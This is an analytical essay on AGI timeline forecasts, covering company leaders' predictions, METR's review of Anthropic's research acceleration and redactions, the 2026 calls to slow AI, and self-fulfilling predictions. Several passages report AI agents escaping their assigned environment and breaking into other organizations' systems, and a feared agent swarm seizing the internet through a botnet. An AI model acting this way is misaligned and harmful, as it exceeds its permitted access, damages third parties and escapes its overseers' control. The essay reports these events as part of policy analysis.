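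AI 2027 seems to have done more good than harm for officials and safety researchers, who can discount the date in its title. It gave them specific situations to prepare for, such as a stolen model or a company that keeps its strongest system secret, and these are worth preparing for whether they come in 2027 or 2035. The group would have served most other readers better by printing its median forecasts beside the title from the start.

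## Forecasts from inside the AI companies

The AI Futures Project made its largest revision because of an estimate of how fast research was moving inside Anthropic. Several leaders of AI companies have given dates of their own, and the main reason to listen to them is that they see this kind of information all the time.

| Leader | When | What he expected | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person | Probably 2025 |
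| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" that matches Nobel prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher (a goal that he said the company might miss) | March 2028 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | October 2023 | A 50% chance of AGI | 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |

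Musk's predicted date passed without any such AI. He had given roughly the same date in 2020, when he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years.

Legg has also kept to one date, which has not yet passed. He wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028. He had reached that view years earlier, after reading Kurzweil, by extrapolating the growth of computing power. If AGI does arrive in 2028, Legg's success will therefore be better evidence for Kurzweil's method than for the value of inside knowledge.

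In December 2025, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years; in May 2026, around 2030 or sooner; and by October, in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The latest date in his range moved from 2035 to 2029, partly because of progress with AI agents, though he still thinks AI needs better memory, more consistent reasoning and the ability to keep learning. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told an interviewer. Like the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, he seems to revise his date only after seeing progress.

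Amodei's company, Anthropic, makes the same forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company its author knew of with an official date for AGI, which Anthropic had given in advice to the US government. The author, who works on AI safety outside Anthropic, was skeptical of the forecast. The period Anthropic named has now begun, and the forecast will be hard to score. AI has arguably reached the required standard in mathematics, but Anthropic named no test that would settle whether it has done so in biology or engineering.

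### Six months that became eighteen

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later it was not, at least outside a few companies. But according to Anthropic, by the second quarter of 2026 Claude was writing much of its code while engineers directed and reviewed the work.

Todd found that this sort of delay was typical. Unlike most other forecasters, company leaders had expected slightly more progress than occurred in the 18 months to October 2026. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

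This rule of thumb comes from a period of very fast progress, when anyone who habitually says "soon" will look more accurate than usual. It is also unclear how to apply it to longer forecasts. If leaders' forecasts run up to a year late whatever their length, Hassabis's forecast implies that AGI would arrive by late 2030. If events take up to three times as long as forecast, it could arrive as late as 2035.

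Company leaders' inside information is probably most useful for short-term forecasts. Anthropic, for example, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An executive who predicts what the public will be able to do with AI in six months may already have watched colleagues do it. Nobody has yet built the models of 2029, so to forecast that year, an executive has to extend a trend like everyone else, though from a more recent starting point and with better data.

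### What the leaders stand to gain

Leaders of AI companies also profit if people believe their forecasts. Building AI takes enormous investment, and investors will pay more for a company they think is two years from AGI than for one they think is twenty years away. Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest public share offering ever when METR published its findings about the company in November 2026, according to the Associated Press story in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

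Influence is another possible motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would favor it. Drawing on long experience with companies' claims, Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Amodei and his colleagues mean what they say. Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously.

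Even an honest forecast from an AI company leader could be years too early, because AI companies, like AGI research in general, probably attract people who already expect AGI soon.

A company's interests do not always favor bold claims, either. Anthropic had promised to take specific steps on security and monitoring by the time AI doubled the pace of its research, so that it made two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, it said that AI had not yet doubled that pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

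Anthropic's public figure of "less than two" was true, but "about two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate would have adjusted Anthropic's figure down when it should have gone up.

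### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR was able to compare the two versions because Anthropic let it examine private data. The main result of that access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

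Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluation of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen key employees. METR's list of its data, which thezvi reprints, includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a small number of requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on records and what people told it.

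Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered only "well-specified" tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

That range matters for forecasts. A milestone that was six years away at the old rate would be 4.6 years away at 1.3 times that rate, three years away at twice the rate, and two years away at three times the rate. These figures assume that the pace stays constant from now on. The original six years would also have to come from a source other than METR's estimate.

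The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

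The interval understates how uncertain the result is. Brinsa explains that it accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models or statistical method. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, so part of the later rise was only catching up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do, in which case comparing its scores with theirs understates its progress.

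The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, but by a different method. According to Rodriguez in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Once Ord allowed for that jump, the remaining trend was less steep. The unreleased models make a single jump less likely, but they cover only a few months.

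Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. That may well be true, but Ord has nothing else to examine.

Outsiders can check some of this with public data. Rodriguez describes an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, who tried this expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But companies began releasing these models in 2024, so most of that acceleration probably occurred during the period METR used as its baseline.

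There is less evidence about ordinary work. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's on how well its AI handles real tasks. METR accepts that its index could overstate progress because it favors tasks that are easy to check. But the index can also miss progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

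### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of the current speedup comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate, taking away 80% of the increase leaves 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2), the figure the AI Futures Project put into its model.

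The 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff had not agreed on a figure of their own. The timing supports a large role for AI, since the rise began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thought other causes had also mattered in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the main parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

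Employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them were far higher. In October, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight because they came from informal Slack polls, in which people voted with emoji and probably did not think for long.

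Even an accurate answer would not have shown how much AI speeds up a whole project. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which researchers spend five writing code and studying results and five waiting for computers to train models. If AI makes the researchers 12 times as fast, their five weeks of work shrink to about three days, but they still wait five weeks. The project then takes 5.4 weeks, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. It would take five weeks even if they worked infinitely fast.

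AI also lets people run more experiments. A researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. These are now easy to try, but they are probably less valuable than the experiments people would have run anyway.

METR also had reason to doubt people's impressions of their own speed, because experienced programmers in an early 2025 experiment took 20% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR could not simply repeat the measurement with better tools. More programmers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably included those who gain most from it, so the new results were likely to understate AI's effect.

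The amount of code engineers write is also an unreliable measure of productivity. The typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say which conclusions they affected. Bot Mutiny lists some of what was removed, including estimates of how fast algorithms are improving and details of possible bottlenecks.

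Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

If METR is right about the speedup, Anthropic has a serious reason to withhold details, because a description of exactly how one company doubled its pace could help every other company do the same. But a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything about its research. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic cut a page because it would help competitors or because it would look bad just before a share sale.

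METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and admitted that the public must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It added that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole. Other experts who saw the same pages might reach a different conclusion.

The redactions also affect some of METR's claims more than others. Readers can see the rise in test scores and argue about it, as Ord did, but they can see very little of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR also reported finding no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that was likely to stop progress within 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. That finding is the closest thing to a forecast in the assessment, and METR is not confident in it, because its view of the bottlenecks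 changed several times as it learned more.

### Believing what nobody else can check

Investors trust a company's audited profits without reading its invoices because auditors follow common rules and can lose their license for breaking them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, six weeks before METR's report, Cotra (2026) argued that AI has no comparable system yet. Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and auditors would have no settled way to measure whether an AI might escape human control. She concluded that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that others cannot examine. The same problem applies to METR's 80%, because there is no accepted way to divide a speedup among its causes.

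Without such rules, readers have to consider who is making the judgment. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that person's work was reviewed by a colleague without that conflict.

METR's reliance on Anthropic for access is a subtler problem than money. Anthropic chose METR and could choose someone else next time, and METR acknowledged that criticizing the redactions might jeopardize its future access. Partway through, Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR reported the cancellation but could not make the company continue.

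METR's criticisms of Anthropic are better evidence of its independence than any statement about funding. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In November, METR said that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

A record of accuracy would help more, but METR has hardly any record with this kind of estimate. Thezvi notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that they simply found what they expected, but it also means their earlier expectations were wrong. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed its threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. That supports METR's finding, though both come largely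 from the same data.

A second reviewer could reduce the dependence on one group's judgment. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If METR reports a doubling, the reader should be about 63% sure that it happened. If a second group that is just as reliable, and makes its mistakes independently, reports the same thing, the reader should be about 87% sure.

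The second report adds much less if Anthropic gives both groups the same selection of data, because a misleading selection could mislead both. A good second reviewer would therefore choose which documents to request and whom to interview, preferably before seeing METR's conclusions. Someone other than Anthropic should also choose the reviewer. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let officials read the full report without giving it to competitors.

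Anthropic has already agreed to somewhat better terms for later work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement from October that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

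Publishing METR's estimate was better than leaving the public only the August report, in which Anthropic described its own pace as less than double. Officials now have a figure from people with no shares to sell, along with a list of reasons it could be wrong. But the redactions make any mistakes harder to find, because only METR and Anthropic can check those pages. Outsiders could correct the AI 2027 model because its authors had published the code.

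Anthropic could partly fix this by promising to release those pages after a year or two. If research really is moving twice as fast, the secrets in them will go out of date sooner.

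## The 2026 calls to slow AI, and predictions that change their own outcome

In 2026, several of the executives who expect AGI within a few years called for its development to slow down, and they used forecasts to help make their case. If governments and rivals had done everything they asked, AGI would have arrived later than they predicted. A missed date could therefore mean either that the forecaster was wrong or that governments and rivals had acted on the calls to slow down.

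### What the dates were for

In May, Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he had used "a little bit provocative" terms partly to make governments, economists and the public prepare more urgently. He told Semafor that the line had been debated beforehand and that he wanted to be authentic about what he thinks. Both explanations can be true, since a forecaster may use vivid words to describe a sincere estimate. But a listener who knows he chose the words partly for their effect may reasonably wonder whether he chose his AGI dates that way too.

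The best-known call of the summer, the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gave no date. In it, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that these companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

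This request hardly depends on an exact forecast. If the tools take years to develop, it makes sense to start now whether automated research is two years away or ten. Leaving out a date probably also made it easier for people with different expectations to sign. Amodei, Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI all signed, although The Decoder noted that the signers did not agree with one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

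In September, Amodei relied much more on dates. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their assigned environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

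Timing was also his reason for rejecting earlier calls for a pause. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a month of delay helps most shortly before AI becomes dangerous, and a government needs a fairly good forecast to know when that is.

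The forecast also determines how much companies would have to slow down. If critical AI is T years away at the current pace, gaining one extra year means working at

T/(T + 1)

of that pace. With one year left, companies would have to halve their pace. With five years left, they would have to slow by only a sixth.

A forecast that machines will soon surpass humans can affect who should make the rules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should set voluntary standards until laws are passed, because legislation takes time and AI is advancing quickly.

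On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the possible speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every four months, the wait would lengthen that interval to six or seven months.

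On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. They wanted companies to prove that their safeguards work before AI crosses each new threshold of ability relative to people. People could apply such a rule without predicting a year, but they would all have to agree on how to measure ability.

### What governments and companies did

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's September essay.

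Governments were much less willing. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Sacks suggested something simpler in a September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, since their companies set the pace and needed nobody's permission. This is a good test of whether a company believes its own forecast, because a company that expects its models to become dangerous within a year has a reason to delay them whatever Congress does.

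The usual reply is that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by going ahead, whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that no company can risk slowing down alone. The reply is weaker if Sacks is right that two companies lead the rest by a widening margin. Each of the two could then delay briefly without the rest catching up, though a long delay would still let somebody catch up.

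When Amodei published his legislative outline in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford the costs and startups could not. Others wanted tougher rules, including Representative Greg Casar, who called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Karpf (2026) had already questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

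TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that, as of mid-September, no company had named a model it would delay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that training will now start in January at the earliest.

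The companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that the evaluators have not received all of that access. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the first essay.

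Six weeks is much less than Amodei had hoped for. Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain a year, and even those would achieve little if a rival built the same system in the meantime.

The forecasts may not have done much to cause these delays either. People may have been reacting more to what AI had just done than to any prediction. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI had broken into other organizations' systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its development, weeks before Amodei's essay.

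### How a prediction can change its own outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described a solvent bank whose customers hear a rumor that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The rumor was false when it started and came true because people believed it. Merton also noted the opposite case, now usually called a self-defeating prediction, in which people respond to a prediction in a way that stops it from coming true.

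A predicted date for AGI can have such effects without being completely false. It may only speed up or delay something that would have happened anyway.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can be accurate even when announcing it changes the outcome. Herbert Simon published a similar result about election forecasts three years before his chess prediction.

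Suppose a forecaster knows how people would react to every possible announcement, and let f(x) be the date on which the event happens if she announces x. Her public forecast is correct if

f(x) = x

Such a date must exist if the event always falls within the range of dates she might announce, say 2027 to 2100, and a tiny change in the announcement never makes the event's date jump. If she announces 2027, the event must come on or after that date, and if she announces 2100, it must come on or before that date. Because the event's date never jumps as she moves the announcement from 2027 to 2100, the two dates must match for at least one announcement.

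For example, imagine an event that would come in 2036 if nobody announced anything. Companies already plan for 2040, so announcing 2040 changes nothing. But each year by which the announced date precedes 2040 makes them hurry and brings the event forward by half a year:

f(x) = 2036 − (2040 − x)/2

The only self-consistent date is 2032. Now suppose that an early date alarms governments instead, and each year by which it precedes 2040 delays the event by half a year:

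f(x) = 2036 + (2040 − x)/2

The only self-consistent date is now a third of the way through 2037.

| Announced date | Event if companies hurry | Event if governments slow them down |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2036 | 2036 |
| 2037⅓ | 2034⅔ | 2037⅓ |
| 2036 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 2032 | 2032 | 2040 |

If a forecaster announces 2036, and that date would have been correct had the forecast changed nothing, the forecast will be two years too late in the first case and two years too early in the second.

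If a small change in the predicted date can cause a large change in the actual date, every prediction a forecaster could announce may turn out wrong. Suppose that predicting any date before 2040 leads a government to ban the research for ten years, which delays the event from 2036 to 2046, while predicting 2040 or later leaves it at 2036.

A prediction can also have more than one correct date. If investors pay for a project only when the announced date is before 2035, the predicted event might come in 2032 with their money and in 2042 without it. A forecaster who announces either year would be right, so accuracy gives her no reason to prefer either. In effect, she chooses the date for everybody, which fits the philosopher Carissa Véliz's view of prediction as a form of power.

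Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a public prediction can be correct even when people react to it, but finding that prediction requires knowing how they will react. For AGI, nobody even knows whether predicting an early date speeds up the work or slows it down.

### Moore's law as an industry target

Moore's law is the best-documented case of a technology forecast that helped to bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, used a few years of data to predict that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised this to every two years.

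From the 1990s, chipmakers wrote the expected pace into joint roadmaps, which listed what each future generation of chips would require and when. A new generation needs new machines, materials and design software, mostly from different companies, and a supplier that is ready three years early earns nothing until the others catch up. The roadmaps let suppliers plan for the same year, so each could invest with less risk. Chipmakers also feared losing customers if they fell behind the schedule. Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

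The target worked only where physics allowed it. Chipmakers had also expected processors' clock speeds to keep rising, but these leveled off in the mid-2000s because the chips were getting too hot. Nobody can know how fast chips would have improved without the roadmaps, so the case shows that an industry can adopt a forecast as its plan, but not how much difference this makes.

AI companies also set target dates, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, and then hire people and order computers to meet them. But they have no shared list of the technical steps to AGI. A predicted date probably affects them more through investors' expectations and fear of rivals than by coordinating their suppliers.

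### Whether early dates feed a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Countries and companies that feel threatened may hurry, neglect safety and stop cooperating, and so start the race they feared, much as customers in Merton's bank run make the bank fail by rushing to withdraw their money. However, the paper doesn't measure this effect, and it discusses talk of winning a race rather than published forecast dates.

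Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) examined the role of time more directly in *To Regulate or Not*, using a mathematical model in which developers choose between working safely and working faster. When somebody can win the race soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, and everyone else is worse off. One reason is that the risk from careless work builds up over time. If such work carries a 5% chance of a ruinous accident each year, a company that cuts corners for three years has a 14% chance of ruin, but one that does so for thirty years has a 79% chance. Companies act on how long they think the race will be, so a forecast that it will end soon could encourage carelessness even if the forecast is wrong.

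The same thing has happened with weapons. In the late 1950s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The United States expanded its own program, and by 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer.

AI's own history has some uncomfortable examples. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning about AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. That March, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and in July he launched xAI.

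The events of 2026, however, are the best evidence that people who expect powerful AI soon can become more cautious. Rival executives publicly agreed that they should slow down, and two of them delayed a model. But the delay was only six weeks, a small effect compared with the founding of OpenAI, and the break-ins may have contributed more to it than the forecasts did. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. On this evidence, early forecasts have probably sped AI up more than they have slowed it.

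The effect of an early date depends on whether a government believes AGI can be controlled. If it believes that whoever builds AGI first will control it, hearing that AGI is two years away gives it a reason to hurry, but if it believes that nobody will be able to control AGI, it has a reason to stop, because there is nothing to win. Trump spoke about winning, while the company employees who signed the July letter wrote about systems that people might not understand or control. Amodei wrote about both, since he also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

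This gives forecasters some influence over how people react. A date published with evidence about how well developers can control their systems is less likely to start a race than a date alone. Someone who hopes to win the race learns more from what Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September than from another estimate of the year. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

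### Scoring a warning that people heeded

Experts warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Programmers said the repairs had worked, while skeptics said the danger had been exaggerated.

The skeptics had some good evidence, because countries that had spent much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few serious failures. This may be partly because they used software that others had already repaired. Still, comparing places that did and didn't heed a warning is one of the few ways to learn whether the repairs were necessary.

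When no such comparison exists, the score should depend on how strong the response was. Suppose a forecaster warns of a disaster that then doesn't happen. If nobody acted, the chance of disaster would be 60% if the forecaster is well informed and 5% if the forecaster is an alarmist.

| Response | Chance of no disaster if the forecaster is well informed | Chance of no disaster if the forecaster is an alarmist |
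|---|---|---|
| Removes 95% of the risk | 97% | 99.75% |
| Removes 10% of the risk | 46% | 95.5% |

After a strong response, a quiet outcome is almost equally likely whether or not the forecaster is an alarmist, so the forecaster deserves neither praise nor blame for it. After a weak response, a quiet outcome is about twice as likely if the forecaster is an alarmist than if not.

The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) counts an earlier warning of this kind as a failed prediction. In 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. The article points out that GPT-2 did not destroy civilization, but OpenAI had never predicted that it would. The warning was still wrong about GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model after nine months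 and no wave of abuse followed, so its caution cannot explain why the harm it feared did not occur. However, later models can do all three of the things OpenAI feared, so it was right about where the technology was heading.

Amodei's September 2026 forecast comes due between March and September 2027. The response to it has been weak so far. If it stays weak and no AI swarm comes close to taking over the internet, that should count against him. It would not be enough to refute him, though, because he predicted what AI could do, not that anyone would let it. Evaluators could get a clearer answer, without waiting for an attack, by testing the claim on a closed network.

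### Forecasts with conditions

A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by saying in advance what the date depends on. If that condition isn't met, nobody scores the forecast, so forecasters can try to prevent an event without hurting their own accuracy. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts this way. Amodei's warning was also conditional, since he feared growing damage if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

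Conditional forecasts are also more useful to the people making the decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether any particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how the expected dates would change with different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

A conditional forecast helps officials choose a policy only if its condition is something they can decide. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This makes her main assumption clear and tells officials what to watch, but they can't decide whether the acceleration will compound. A forecast conditional on a 90-day wait between models would help them decide whether to require that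 wait.

Even then, a conditional forecast can mislead, because governments are more likely to act when the danger is greater. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a safety law would halve the risk of disaster in either case.

| | Chance that the law passes | Chance of disaster with the law | Chance of disaster without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 80% | 20% | 40% |
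| AI is easy to control | 20% | 1% | 2% |

An accurate forecaster would give a 16% chance of disaster if the law passes and a 10% chance if it does not. An official who compared the two figures would conclude that the law is dangerous, although it halves the risk whether AI is hard or easy to control. The law passes mostly when AI is hard to control, so the 16% figure mainly reflects how bad the situation already was. To find the law's effect, the official has to compare what would happen with and without it in the same situation.

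Forecasters can also use conditions as excuses for failed predictions. Somebody could argue that even Anthropic's six-week delay falls under the AI Futures Project's exception for a "substantial deliberate slowdown". A forecaster could set a minimum in advance, for example six months of delayed training across the leading companies, and name someone else to decide whether the delay reached it.

A conditional date can still affect its own outcome. If a forecaster predicts AGI by 2030 without a slowdown, companies may hurry because they doubt a slowdown will happen. Publishing both dates, such as 2030 at the current pace and 2033 if a law requires a wait between models, would at least let officials see how much time the forecaster thinks the law would gain.

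## Arguments for preparing without predicting a date

Some critics would publish neither of those dates. They think people should stop predicting the year AGI will arrive and prepare for it anyway. Some argue that nobody can justify such a date, and others argue that dates do harm. A few who work on AI safety argue that a better date would hardly change what anyone should do.

### Popper on predicting future knowledge

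The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. He was attacking "historicism", the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist can work out what must come next, as Marxists claimed to do. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it.

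This argument seems to fit AGI especially well. If building AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, a forecaster who could describe that idea could start building AGI now.

But a forecaster may be able to predict that a discovery will come, and roughly when, without knowing what it is. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. Similarly, the people who extended the trend in computer chess in 1989 predicted almost exactly when a machine would beat the champion, though they could not have designed Deep Blue. Mises Wire adds that Popper's main premise, that we cannot know future knowledge now, is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, the premise must be true, but it doesn't tell us how much of the future depends on that knowledge.

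Popper's argument is even weaker against probabilistic forecasts. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down next year but can estimate how many will. Davidson's calculation from ignorance treated discoveries the same way, so it did not require anyone to know a discovery in advance.

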